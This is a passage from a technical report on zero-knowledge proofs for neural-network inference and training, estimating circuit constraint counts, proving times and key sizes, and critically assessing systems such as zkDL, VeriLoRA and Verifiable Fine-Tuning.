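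Proofs have become larger and slower to check. Groth16 proofs take milliseconds to verify on Zakharov's desktop, whereas Solberg's 4,096-token proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A customer would not want that with every reply, although an auditor might. The larger proofs have had one advantage since the December 2026 warning about BN254. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, while Bionetta, zkLLM and ZKTorch all depend on pairings over elliptic curves.

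Some reported proving times are estimates based on smaller measurements. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2 on GPUs from CPU measurements on networks at most a third as wide. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns training, adds up separate benchmarks of individual operations. Neither method accounts for the time spent moving data between operations, which can be large.

### How a valid proof can still mislead

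The most dangerous fault in a circuit is a missing constraint. For example, rounding 1,234 with a scale factor of 100 gives a quotient of 12 and a remainder of 34, since 12 · 100 + 34 = 1,234. If the circuit doesn't check that the remainder lies between 0 and 99, a prover can supply 90 and −7,766, which satisfy the same equation, and continue the computation with 90 instead of 12. The network's output can then be almost anything, and the proof still verifies.

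Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a missing check, because honest proofs pass with or without it. The verifier can't detect it either, because it has only the proof. Xue and colleagues note that attackers have already used such gaps in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions.

Developers are also tempted to remove checks, since many are redundant and each one adds proving time. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Each range check follows from the other and the sum, so removing one is safe. Removing both would allow x = 1,000 and y = −990. Xue and colleagues built a tool that drops a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it, and that records each justification so that it can't drop two checks that each rely on the other. It removed a quarter of the constraints on average from circuits that ezkl and ZKML generated,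 and cut proving time by a third.

Wrap-around, which PA-FL Lite's range checks guard against, is a bigger danger in small fields, where a network's ordinary intermediate values already come close to the prime. Solberg bounds every quantity to rule it out and tests the bounds with forgeries. One forgery changed every token a small test model generated. The final circuit rejects it, but a slightly looser version of the same check would have accepted it. Tests like these are worth asking for when choosing a proof system, because benchmark times don't measure resistance to forgery.

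Even a flawless proof covers only the rounded model, so rounding error is a separate problem. Rounding too little can also reduce precision. The older tool keras2circom doesn't rescale between layers, so in a 30-layer network it can scale each weight by at most about 340, which leaves fewer than nine bits of precision. Bionetta does rescale, and its largest relative error was about 0.5% with 15 fractional bits and 0.004% with 30. Zakharov and colleagues measured these errors on random inputs, so it is still unclear how often rounding would change the label of a real photo.

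The loss of accuracy is easier to see in language models. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next word as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% higher for a common 8-bit format that doesn't have to be provable. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions score at most 1.7 points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers in the attention layers, and estimates that using wider numbers there would add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

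## Counting the constraints of one training step

Compiling the weights into the circuit, as *Bionetta* does, only works while they stay fixed. Training changes them at every step, so the circuit has to take them as inputs alongside the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) does this, extending an earlier prover for inference to gradient descent. When the weights are inputs, each product of a weight and an input takes one constraint.

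A client in a federation starts each round from weights that the aggregator knows, but compiling them into the circuit as constants would help only with the first step. Even in that step, many of the multiplications are between the client's data and the error, neither of which is constant.

### Products in a dense layer

In a dense layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias, a constant that training also adjusts. Suppose the layer has n inputs and m outputs, and the mini-batch holds B examples. A training step computes three matrix products:

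- **Forward products.** For each example, each of the m outputs multiplies the n inputs by n weights. This takes B·n·m multiplications.
- **Weight gradients.** The backward pass arrives with an error signal for each output, which measures how fast the loss changes with that output. A weight's gradient is its input times the error signal of its output, summed over the batch. This takes another B·n·m.
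- **Input gradients.** The layer below needs its own error signals, which are weighted sums of this layer's error signals, using the same weights. This takes B·n·m again.

A dense layer therefore needs 3·B·n·m constraints for its products. The first layer needs only 2·B·n·m, because it has no earlier layer to pass an error signal to.

### ReLU, rounding and hashing

The circuit also has to round every finished sum. It does this by splitting the sum into bits, which takes one constraint per bit. The counts below assume 64 bits per sum, which is generous.

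As in *Bionetta*, the split also yields the sign bit, so ReLU needs only one further constraint. Its derivative, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, is the same bit. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by it, which adds one more constraint. Both passes must use the same bit, or a prover could treat a unit as active in the forward pass and inactive in the backward pass. *zkDL* (2023), a proof system for training, handles ReLU with a protocol separate from the rest of the arithmetic, so it has to enforce this link explicitly.

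For one dense layer, the circuit has to round:

- B·m outputs in the forward pass
- B·n input gradients in the backward pass (none for the first layer)
- n·m + m updated weights and biases

The learning rate is a public constant, so scaling the gradient by it adds no constraints. The circuit sums the gradient over the batch before rounding, so each weight needs only one rounding per step, whatever the batch size. With 64-bit splits, that rounding takes as many constraints as 64 products. Lookups like those in *Bionetta* would reduce the constraints for rounding but not for the products.

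The proof also has to tie the batch, the old weights and the new weights to their commitments. PA-FL Lite's row hash takes 1,095 constraints for 18 values, or about 61 per value. At that rate, hashing takes about 61 constraints for every number in the batch and about 122 for every weight, since its old and new values are both hashed.

Packing seven 32-bit values into one field element would reduce the hash to about nine constraints per value. But the circuit must then check that each unpacked old weight fits in 32 bits, or the prover could unpack the same element into different numbers. The new weights already have such a check from their rounding. Altogether, packing would reduce the count from 122 constraints per weight to about 50.

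### A small network and a medium one

The first example is a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, a common size for recognising handwritten digits in 28×28 images. With a batch of 32, the first layer needs 2 · 32 · 784 · 128 = 6,422,528 products and the second needs 3 · 32 · 128 · 10 = 122,880, for a total of about 6.5 million.

The training step rounds 4,096 hidden outputs, 320 final outputs, 4,096 error signals and 101,770 weights and biases, which adds about 7.1 million constraints at 64 each. The loss here is squared error, whose gradient at the output is a difference and adds no constraints. Hashing the 32 images, their labels and both sets of weights without packing takes 13.9 million constraints, more than half of the total. If the images come from a committed dataset of 60,000, each also needs a 16-level Merkle path of about 3,900 constraints, but the 32 paths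 together add only 0.12 million.

The second example is VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014, in its usual version for 32×32 colour images. It has eight convolution layers and one dense layer. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and applies the same weights at every position, so its forward pass computes B × (weights) × (positions) products. The backward pass of a convolution is also a convolution, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* notes, so the factor of three still holds.

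The fourth convolution layer, for example, has 589,824 weights and applies them at 64 positions, which gives 37.7 million multiply-adds (a product added to a running sum). Over all layers, one image takes 152.8 million. A training step with a batch of 16 needs 7.3 billion products, excluding the first layer's input gradients.

| Constraints, in millions | 784-128-10, batch 32 | VGG-11, batch 16 |
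|---|---|---|
| Products | 6.5 | 7,305 |
| Rounding and ReLU | 7.1 | 810 |
| Max-pooling (keeping the largest of four values) | none | about 100 |
| Hashing batch and weights, unpacked | 13.9 | 1,129 |
| Total | 27.6 | about 9,300 |

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how much time and memory a proof will take. VGG-11 has 91 times as many weights as the small network but needs about 340 times as many constraints, even with half the batch size. Its filters use each weight about 17 times per image on average, while a dense layer uses each weight once. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) reports that proving time and memory for inference also grew in line with the number of operations.

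### What a real training circuit needed

These totals assume a carefully written circuit. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from an implemented circuit. In this system, workers train on readings from certified devices and prove each step with Groth16. The network has nine inputs from a wearable sensor, six outputs for the wearer's activity and no hidden layer, so it has 54 weights and six biases.

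| Circuit | Constraints | Proving time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device registration | 150,696 | 5.5 s | 0.06 GB |
| Training step, 10 examples | 2,398,897 | 42.6 s | 1.03 GB |
| Training step, 20 examples | 4,690,549 | 79.6 s | 2.03 GB |
| Training step, 30 examples | 6,981,385 | 106.1 s | 2.76 GB |
| Training step, 40 examples | 9,273,517 | 155.3 s | 4.03 GB |

The registration circuit only checks a device's certificate and contains no network. In the other rows only the batch size varies, so the table gives no direct evidence of how the work of proving grows with the size of the model. The rate for Groth16 is fairly steady, between 15 and 18 microseconds per constraint for the training circuits and about 17 for the largest. The registration circuit took 37, probably because start-up time makes up a larger share of the total in a small circuit.

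Each extra example adds about 229,000 constraints, although a step on this network needs fewer than 200 products per example. That is over a thousand constraints per product, and at that rate even the 784-128-10 step would need several billion. The count is high partly because Lee and colleagues built on an earlier prototype by Heiss, Grünewald and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Blockchain-based Federated Learning through Verifiable Off-chain Computations*. ZoKrates, the language they used, offered only unsigned integers, so the program stores a separate sign flag with every value. It also replaces ordinary arithmetic with versions that check for overflow and work out the sign of the result, and each of these checks takes many constraints.

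Checking that a certified device signed the data is cheap by comparison. It makes up about 2% of the largest circuit.

Heiss and colleagues found that proving a step with 40 examples on a 16-core desktop took 17.45 GB of memory, or about 1.9 kB per constraint. ZoKrates fixes the size of the inputs when it compiles the program, so changing the batch size means compiling a new circuit and running the setup again. The setup took Heiss and colleagues 45 minutes for the largest batch, but Lee and colleagues later needed three minutes for a slightly larger circuit.

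Lee and colleagues ran training 300 times at each batch size. At their measured speed, proving 300 steps with 40 examples each would take about 13 hours. The trained model would consist of 60 numbers, and it reached at most 62% accuracy with one worker.

### From constraints to hours and terabytes

PA-FL Lite is slower per constraint and has larger keys, at about 40 microseconds and 730 bytes of proving key, compared with 17 microseconds and 430 bytes for Lee and colleagues. Using both rates gives a range for the two examples:

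| | 784-128-10, batch 32 | VGG-11, batch 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 27.6 million | 9.3 billion |
| Proving time for one step | 8 to 18 minutes | 44 hours to 4.3 days |
| Proving key | 12 to 20 GB | 4 to 7 TB |
| Memory, at Heiss and colleagues' rate | 53 GB | 18 TB |

The VGG-11 column is an extrapolation to a circuit a thousand times larger than the largest in either set of measurements, so it only indicates the scale. Running the prover on GPUs could reduce proving time considerably, and streaming its data from disk could save memory, but neither would make the key much smaller.

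*Zero-knowledge proofs for Aptos Keyless*, a design note on a blockchain login system, estimates that a compressed Groth16 proving key takes about 160 bytes per constraint, equivalent to five small group elements. It largely sets aside proving on users' devices because even a 100,000-constraint circuit would require a 15 MiB download. Even compressed, the VGG-11 key would take up 1.5 TB at that rate. The federated test in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), which also relies on Groth16, used a model with only 1,000 parameters.

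Groth16 on the BN254 curve also has a limit on circuit size. In the toy example, the two constraints corresponded to the points X = 1 and X = 2. A real prover instead uses the powers of a number whose n-th power is 1, because a fast Fourier transform can then handle polynomials over millions of points. Such a number exists only if n divides the field's prime minus one. For BN254, the largest power of two that does is 2²⁸, or 268,435,456. iden3's *snarkjs*, which PA-FL Lite uses for its proofs, accepts at most that many constraints. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a public setup ceremony running since 2019, covers circuits up to the same size.

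Circuits close to this limit exist. The storage network Filecoin ran its own ceremony for up to 2²⁷ constraints, and Protocol Labs Research reports proofs of over 100 million constraints, limited only by the size of the parameters it has to distribute.

The 784-128-10 step uses about a tenth of the limit. The VGG-11 step exceeds it by a factor of 35, and even a batch of one wouldn't fit, since a single image needs 456 million products. Moving to the BLS12-381 curve raises the limit to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which is still too low for the 7.3 billion products in a batch of 16.

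### Cutting the training into pieces

Training can be proved in parts. Zhibo Xing, Zijian Zhang and colleagues did this in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain*, after finding that converting a simple gradient descent with 90 samples and 100 rounds (passes over the data) into a circuit needed more than 100 GB of memory. They split the training into identical pieces, so one small circuit and one setup work for every piece, and the trainer can prove the pieces in parallel.

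Training is stateful, as Allen and colleagues point out, so each piece must start from the weights the previous one produced. In Xing and colleagues' scheme, the weights before and after each piece are public inputs of its proof. To hide them, the trainer adds a random number to each weight and adjusts the verification key to cancel the change. A short extra proof shows that the trainer used the same random numbers on one piece's output and the next piece's input, so the verifier can compare the masked values directly.

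The training data stay in the witness, with no commitment to them. Each proof therefore shows only that some data would lead from the old weights to the new ones, and a trainer could invent different data for each proof.

Xing and colleagues tested the scheme on two small tasks:

| | House prices | Iris flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 90 | 75 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,200 |
| One piece covers | one round | one sample in one round |
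| Proofs | 500 | 90,000 |
| Time per proof | 50 s | 90 s |
| Time to check one proof | 1.55 s | 25.75 s |
| Total proving time, one after another | 7 hours | 94 days |

They estimate that, without splitting, the setup for the iris task would take at least 30 TiB of memory and nearly 1,000 days. Splitting makes the job possible, but their headline running time of less than a minute assumes that every proof runs in parallel, which takes 500 processors for house prices. Even then, the iris proofs take 90 seconds each.

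Checking is a bigger problem because the verifier has to check every piece separately, which takes 27 days of computing for the iris task. A laptop could train the same model in seconds, so the proofs as a whole are no longer succinct.

Smaller pieces also add some work overall. In the house-price example, a piece of one round has just under a million constraints and takes 50.7 seconds to prove, while a piece of ten rounds takes 439 seconds. Proving all 500 rounds one after another would take about seven hours with the small pieces and just over six with the larger ones. Xing and colleagues still prefer small pieces because the whole proof finishes sooner when there are enough processors.

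### When "billions" is right

These counts give a way to test the figure of "billions" that Nijsse and colleagues cite. If M is the number of multiply-adds per example and W the number of weights, a training step with unpacked hashing needs roughly

3 · B · M + 186 · W

constraints, where the 186 covers the rounding and hashing for each weight. Rounding the activations adds some more, mainly in convolutional networks.

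In a dense network M is about equal to W, so with a batch of 32 each weight needs about 282 constraints. Such a network reaches the 2²⁸ limit at just under a million weights and a billion constraints at about 3.5 million weights. For networks with fewer than 3.5 million weights, "billions" overstates the number of constraints in a well-written circuit, though less careful circuits, such as the ZoKrates ones, can reach billions with far fewer weights.

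Convolutional networks reach billions of constraints much sooner. ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 0.27 million weights, takes about 41 million multiply-adds per 32×32 image. A training step on a batch of 32 needs 3.9 billion products, and over 4 billion constraints once rounding is included.

The water plants' own detector is small enough that whether a training step takes billions of constraints depends on its architecture. The proof and root in PA-FL Lite add about 0.2% to a model update, which suggests roughly 100,000 weights at four bytes each. If the detector used each weight once per example, a step with 32 examples would take under 30 million constraints, or around ten minutes of proving. Nijsse and colleagues describe the standard detectors in this field as networks that read sliding windows of sensor data, often with convolutions. A convolution that applied each weight at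 100 time steps would bring the step to about a billion constraints. In either case, Nijsse and colleagues are right that proving training would take far more constraints than the 297,736 in their check.

For language models, the figure is too low. GPT-2 uses its roughly 0.1 billion weights once for every token, so the forward and backward passes of one training step on a 1,024-token passage take about 300 billion products. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, concludes that verifiable training remains resource-intensive and rarely scales to modern models. All of these counts assume one constraint per product, but newer systems such as *zkLLMPoT* need fewer because they prove whole matrix products with sumcheck.

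## Proving one training step with a specialised protocol

Most of the 9.3 billion constraints in a VGG-11 training step come from products, with one constraint per product. Sumcheck removes these constraints for inference, and it does the same for training because the backward pass of a layer is two more matrix products. Rounding and commitments still take computation, and most of the design work in training protocols goes into reducing it.

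### The backward pass as two matrix products

A dense layer has a matrix A of inputs and a matrix G of error signals, each with one row per example, and a matrix W of weights. The three products from the previous section are the outputs Z = A·W, the weight gradient Aᵀ·G and the input gradient G·Wᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

The matrices from the earlier sumcheck example can serve again, with the second one now acting as the weights:

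A = (1 2 / 3 4), W = (5 6 / 7 8), Z = (19 22 / 43 50)

With targets (18 22 / 44 48) and squared-error loss, G = (1 0 / −1 2), up to a constant factor. The weight gradient is (−2 6 / −2 8) and the input gradient is (5 7 / 7 9).

To check the weight gradient, the verifier picks random numbers, say 2 for the gradient's rows and 3 for its columns, and uses them to combine the gradient's four entries into one value, 34. The prover combines A's columns using 2, which gives (3, 5), and G's columns using 3, which gives (−2, 8). If the gradient is right, 3 · (−2) + 5 · 8 must equal 34, and it does. The protocol then continues as in the forward pass.

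This sum has one term per example, so a batch of 64 takes six rounds. The sum for the input gradient has one term per output, so a layer with 1,024 outputs takes ten rounds. In the first layer of the 784-128-10 network, a step with 32 examples needs 6.4 million products. With sumcheck, the prover's extra work grows with the number of matrix entries, about 234,000 here, rather than with the number of products.

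### What the prover still has to commit to

Each sumcheck ends with a claim about the value of a weighted sum of a matrix's entries. The prover must prove that claim against a commitment it made before the verifier chose the random numbers. Commitments also stop the prover from using one W in the forward pass and another in the backward pass.

In a plain chain of matrix products, the prover could work back from the last output to the first input and commit to nothing in between. Rounding and ReLU break the chain, because the next layer receives a rounded copy of Z with the negative values set to zero. The prover has to supply the missing pieces as new private values. In *zkDL* there are five for every hidden unit and example:

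- the magnitude of the rounded output
- its sign bit
- the remainder from that rounding
- the rounded gradient that arrives from the layer above
- the remainder from rounding the gradient

The magnitude and the sign bit together determine the activation, so the activation needs no commitment of its own. The prover also commits to the batch, the weights and the weight gradients.

zkDL uses Pedersen commitments. The prover multiplies each entry by its own public point on an elliptic curve and adds up the results, which takes one slow curve operation per entry. In return, adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values, so the verifier can assemble the commitment to Z from the commitments to its pieces. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms on the curve could open the same commitment to different weights, so the December 2026 warning also matters for any deployment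 of zkDL on BN254.

### How zkReLU handles the activation and its derivative

Suppose a layer scales its numbers by 16 and keeps eight bits, and a unit's output is −74. This rounds to −5 with a remainder of 6, since −5 · 16 + 6 = −74. The prover stores a sign bit of 1, a magnitude of 123 (which is −5 + 128) and the remainder 6. One equation ties the pieces to the output:

16 · 123 − 2,048 · 1 + 6 = −74

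The activation is (1 − sign) · magnitude, which is 0. The error signal passed back through the unit is (1 − sign) · rounded gradient, which is also 0. To make the unit count as active, a prover would have to claim a sign bit of 0. But the magnitude must lie between 0 and 127 and the remainder between −8 and 7, so the left-hand side would then be at least −8.

Since both rules use the same sign bit, zkReLU proves them together. The verifier picks a random number u, and the prover shows that

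(1 − u) · activation + u · error signal = (1 − sign) · ((1 − u) · magnitude + u · rounded gradient)

A single sumcheck covers this for every unit and example. It uses one set of committed sign bits, so the forward and backward passes must use the same bits.

All of this depends on the range checks. With the 32-bit numbers and 16-bit rounding that zkDL uses, the five pieces total 96 bits per unit and example. For a layer of 4,096 units and a batch of 128, that is about 50 million bits, more than the 33 million weights in the whole two-layer network. zkReLU uses random numbers to combine all the checks into one claim about the inner product of two long vectors, which it proves with an existing protocol called Bulletproofs. The prover's work still grows with the number of bits, but the proof size grows only with the logarithm of that number.

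The first version of the paper compares zkReLU with a general-purpose sumcheck prover that splits numbers into bits. On a two-layer network 64 units wide, with a batch of 16, the general prover took 12 seconds and zkReLU took 0.033 seconds. The general prover exceeded the 1,000-second limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and bit-splitting took over 90% of its time in the runs that finished.

### Merging layers and steps

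Training has to run layer by layer and step by step, but the trainer doesn't have to prove the layers and steps in that order, because it has already computed and committed to everything before proving starts. zkDL's later version uses this in a circuit design called FAC4DNN, which merges the proofs of many layers and steps.

To merge the claims for eight layers, the verifier sends random multipliers, and the prover runs one sumcheck on the weighted sum of the eight claims. If any layer's product is wrong, the weighted sum is almost certainly wrong. If the layers differ in size, the prover pads the smaller ones with zeros. Claims from different training steps can be merged in the same way. The proof size grows with the logarithm of the number of merged claims.

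The later version gives these times for a batch of 64:

| What the prover merges | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 s |
| All layers of one step | 6.2 s |
| 16 or more steps | 0.84 s on average |

Merging layers doesn't remove much arithmetic. Most of the speedup probably comes from the GPU working on all the layers at once instead of handling many small jobs in turn. That would explain why merging the eight hidden layers makes the proof almost exactly eight times faster. A prover with only a few processor cores should gain much less.

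### What "under one second" includes

The later version reports a proving time of less than a second per batch update for a network with 8 layers and 10 million parameters, at a batch size of 64. By the formula in the previous section, a Groth16 circuit for the same step would need about 3.8 billion constraints, 14 times the limit for BN254. The improvement over a flat circuit is large, even after allowing for the GPU.

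The 0.84 seconds is an average over 16 merged steps, which together take about 13 seconds to prove. Proving a single step on its own takes 6.2 seconds. For example, a client in a federation that trains for one step per round would wait this long for each proof.

The test network is also about as easy to prove as a network of that size can be. It is a stack of dense layers with ReLU and a squared-error loss, so there is no softmax or normalisation to prove. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and the prover ran on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

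zkDL doesn't use recursion, which Kaizen, a 2024 system, later applied to training. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 782 steps, or about 49 separate proofs of 16 steps each, and the verifier has to check all of them. Privacy also holds only against a verifier who follows the protocol. The first version describes this party as a trusted body such as a government, which talks to the trainer and then announces the result. Everyone else has to take its word.

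The first version also defines a batch update as the forward and backward passes, and its equations stop at the weight gradients. Pedersen commitments are additive, so the verifier can subtract the committed gradient from the committed weights without the trainer's help. But the gradient is scaled by 2³² and the weights by 2¹⁶, so the trainer would also have to round every new weight and prove that each remainder is in range. For 10 million weights, that adds 10 million remainders to check at every step.

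The first version reported proving each step in under a minute, with a proof under 20 kB, for a network with 16 layers and more than 200 million parameters at a batch size of 128. It used two 32-core server processors and no GPU. That is at least 3.3 million weights per second, compared with 1.6 million for a single merged step on a GPU in the later version. A higher rate on older, slower hardware would be odd, so the two timings probably don't cover the same work, and the later figures are safer to quote.

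zkDL does commit to the data. The trainer commits to each example separately before training, because shuffling puts an example in a different batch on every pass, and the verifier adds up the commitments for each batch. A Merkle tree over the examples also lets copyright owners ask whether their work is in the dataset. Confirming that an image is absent takes about 0.05 milliseconds. This only finds exact copies, since changing one pixel changes the hash.

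### Fine-tuning with a low-rank update

Language models are far larger than any network zkDL covers. One way to prove something about their training is to use a method that changes few parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices to get W + U·V, and trains only U and V. In a 13-billion-parameter model, where the usual width is 5,120, a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix W has 26.2 million entries. At rank 8, U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, so together they have 81,920 entries, 320 times fewer than W.

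Every step still uses the frozen weights W. The forward pass multiplies by W, and the error signals pass back through W to reach the adapters (the U and V matrices) in lower layers. LoRA removes only the products needed for the gradient of W, about a third of the total. This would save a modest amount of work in a flat circuit. It saves much more in a sumcheck proof, where the products already took little work to prove, because LoRA also removes the gradient commitment and the rounding for 26.2 million weights at every step. The prover commits to W once and reuses that commitment. The largest remaining load is the rounding of activations and error signals, which grows with the length of the text.

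*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to prove such a step. The system, now called VeriLoRA, covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. It proves matrix products with sumcheck and the other functions with lookups. One of these functions is SwiGLU, the activation in Llama models, and the system proves its value and derivative together. Softmax needs no new lookup table in the backward pass, because its derivative is built from outputs already proved in the forward pass.

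*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on one 80 GB A100, about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. Commitments take another 156 to 554 seconds. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), also report about 250 seconds for OPT-13B, an open language model from 2022, and note that the proof covers a single mini-batch. At that speed, a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

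For comparison, *zkLLMPoT* estimates 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, leaving out the backward pass and the update. These steps might therefore add about as much time as the forward pass, although the two systems' measurements differ too much for a precise ratio.

Liao and colleagues describe their check of a matrix product as an unweighted sum over all rows and columns. For the small example above, this only tests whether the entries of Z add up to 134, so a prover could claim 20 and 21 in place of 19 and 22. The standard protocol prevents this by first weighting the rows and columns with random numbers. Liao and colleagues' code may well do the same, but anyone who plans to rely on it should check.

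### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, go further and aim to prove a whole LoRA run. The verifier holds a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset, and a hash of a manifest that fixes the training program. The proof asserts that private batches and optimiser states exist for which four things hold:

1. Every example in every batch belongs to the committed dataset, and the batches follow the declared sampling rule.
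2. Each pass over the data respects declared quotas, such as a ceiling on medical examples.
3. Each update to the adapters follows AdamW with the declared settings, within a tolerance. AdamW is a common optimiser that keeps a running average of every weight's gradient and another of its square.
4. A chain of hashes links each step to the next, from the starting weights to the released ones.

The system proves each step separately and then folds the proofs into one by recursion. Proving a step takes 16.8 seconds at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for sequences of 2,048 tokens, on a server with two to four 80 GB GPUs. The final proof is about 4 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check. Perplexity is 2% to 3% higher than with ordinary LoRA training. When Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate or an AdamW setting partway through, the proof failed.

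These results would be remarkable, but several details make them hard to rely on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists the base model as not reported, and Akgül and colleagues describe the prover only as a "modern SNARK/STARK stack". Proving time also nearly doubles between rank 8 and rank 16, even though the work on the frozen model doesn't depend on the rank. Extrapolating to rank zero leaves only two to eight seconds to prove the frozen model's forward and backward passes, while VeriLoRA needs two minutes to prove a whole step on a 3-billion-parameter model. Either the base model is small or the proof covers only part of its computation.

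The tolerance is a bigger worry. Akgül and colleagues accept an update if each weight is within a set margin of the computed value. The margin is the softmax error budget (0.003 by default) plus the rounding error. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per step, which for LoRA is commonly 0.0001. Taken literally, this rule would allow errors 30 times larger than the update. Over 3,000 steps they could add up to 9 per weight, while adapter weights are normally far below 1, so a dishonest trainer could give the adapter almost any weights. The actual circuit may use a tighter bound.

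The declared precision has a similar problem, because it is too coarse for the optimiser's averages. With 14 fractional bits, the smallest positive number is about 0.00006. The square of any gradient below about 0.005 therefore rounds to zero, and so does the constant of 10⁻⁸ that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero.

Sampling has two modes. In public mode, anyone can recompute the batches from a shared seed. In private mode, the batch choices stay hidden and come from a random value that the trainer never reveals. Unless someone else helps choose that value, the trainer controls the batch order.

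Akgül and colleagues also simulate a federation of 200 clients, in which the aggregator checks proofs for a random 10% of client steps per round. They report catching tampering with over 99% probability within two rounds. Assuming independent draws, exceeding 99% requires at least 44 altered steps across the two rounds. A single dishonest client that alters one step per round would have a 19% chance of being caught in that time.

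### A checklist for claims about training proofs

A headline such as "13 billion parameters" or "under one second" can describe very different amounts of work. Six questions settle most of the difference:

- **Which model, and how much of it changes?** A LoRA proof for a 13-billion-parameter model may cover updates to only a few million adapter weights.
- **What batch size and sequence length?** In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, going from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raises the time per step from 16.8 to 40 seconds.
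- **What hardware?** Multiply the time by the number of GPUs before comparing systems, and ask about memory.
- **What number format?** Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing systems prove a fixed-point version of training, while GPUs normally train in floating point. The proof then covers a different computation from the one that ran, unless the trainer really trains in fixed point. If the proof allows a tolerance, compare it with the size of one update.
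- **Did the trainer commit to the data before training, and who chose the batches?** A commitment made afterwards lets the trainer pick whichever data suit the result.
- **Does the proof cover one step or a chain of steps?** Proofs of separate steps say nothing about the run unless the final weights of each step match the starting weights of the next.

| | zkDL (later version) | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
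|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 million weights, all trained | 3 to 13 billion, adapters trained | not reported, adapters trained |
| Batch | 64 images | one mini-batch | 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Hardware | one A100 | one 80 GB A100 | two to four 80 GB GPUs |
| Number format | 32-bit fixed point | fixed point | fixed point, with a tolerance |
| Data | committed example by example | batch committed | whole dataset committed, with quotas |
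| Steps | merged in groups, no recursion | one | a full run, by recursion |
| Time per step | 0.84 s on average, 6.2 s for one step | 122–249 s | 16.8–31.2 s |

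## Proving a whole training run

One epoch (a single pass over the training data) of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16. Written as one flat circuit, the epoch has about 29 trillion constraints, far too many to prove in one piece. A trainer can prove the steps separately, but the verifier then has to check thousands of proofs and confirm that they fit together. Recursion does both checks inside the proof, so the verifier checks one short proof for the whole run.

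### Linking the steps

Each step can have a valid proof even if the steps don't form one continuous training run. The toy model from the start of this report has input 4, target 14 and a learning rate of 0.01, and its best weight is 3.5. Honest training moves the weight from 3 to 3.16 in the first step and to 3.2688 in the second. A dishonest trainer could prove the first step, then prove a "second step" that starts from 3.5 instead of 3.16. The prediction at 3.5 is exactly 14, so the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change. Both proofs are valid, and the trainer seems to have found the best weight in two steps.

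To prevent this, every proof in the chain has the same four public inputs: a commitment to the dataset, a commitment to the starting weights, a commitment to the current weights, and a step counter. Proof number t + 1 then shows four things:

1. A valid proof number t exists for the same dataset and the same starting weights.
2. This step starts from the weights that proof t committed to.
3. The batch is the one that the declared rule gives for step t + 1, and every example in it belongs to the committed dataset.
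4. One training step on that batch produces the weights in the new commitment.

At step 0 there is no earlier proof, and the current weights must equal the starting weights. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and the trainer can delete the others. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation.

The chain has to include everything the algorithm carries from one step to the next. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, so the committed state is three times the size of the model. If the commitment left out the averages, the trainer could replace them with any values between steps.

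To set the batch order, the circuit can hash a seed with the step counter to get the positions of the 16 images. Proving that they belong to a dataset of 50,000 takes 16 Merkle paths, or about 62,000 constraints with Poseidon, a small fraction of the training step's constraints. The verifier should pick the seed only after the trainer has committed to the data. The same seed can also determine random choices within a step, such as which units dropout switches off.

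If the trainer can choose the starting weights freely, it can start from a model already trained on undeclared data, run a few honest steps and prove those. The starting weights should therefore come from a public seed or from a model the verifier already knows. In federated learning the aggregator supplies them, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Where the overhead comes from

The prover shows that the previous proof was valid by running the verifier's program inside the new proof. This can turn a check that takes a processor a fraction of a second into millions of constraints.

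Much of the work is hashing. The verifier of a sumcheck proof recomputes the random numbers by hashing the prover's messages, and if the commitments are hash-based, it also checks many Merkle paths. One of the systems below produces a 1.63 MB proof. Hashing all of it would take about 700 million constraints with SHA-256, well over the limit for Groth16 on BN254, and about 3 million with Poseidon.

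Elliptic curves cause a different problem, because the coordinates of a curve's points are in a finite field with a different prime from the one the circuit uses. The circuit has to imitate every multiplication in the other field with several smaller ones, plus carries and range checks. Some systems avoid this by alternating between two curves, chosen so that the circuit for each curve uses the same prime as the other curve's coordinates.

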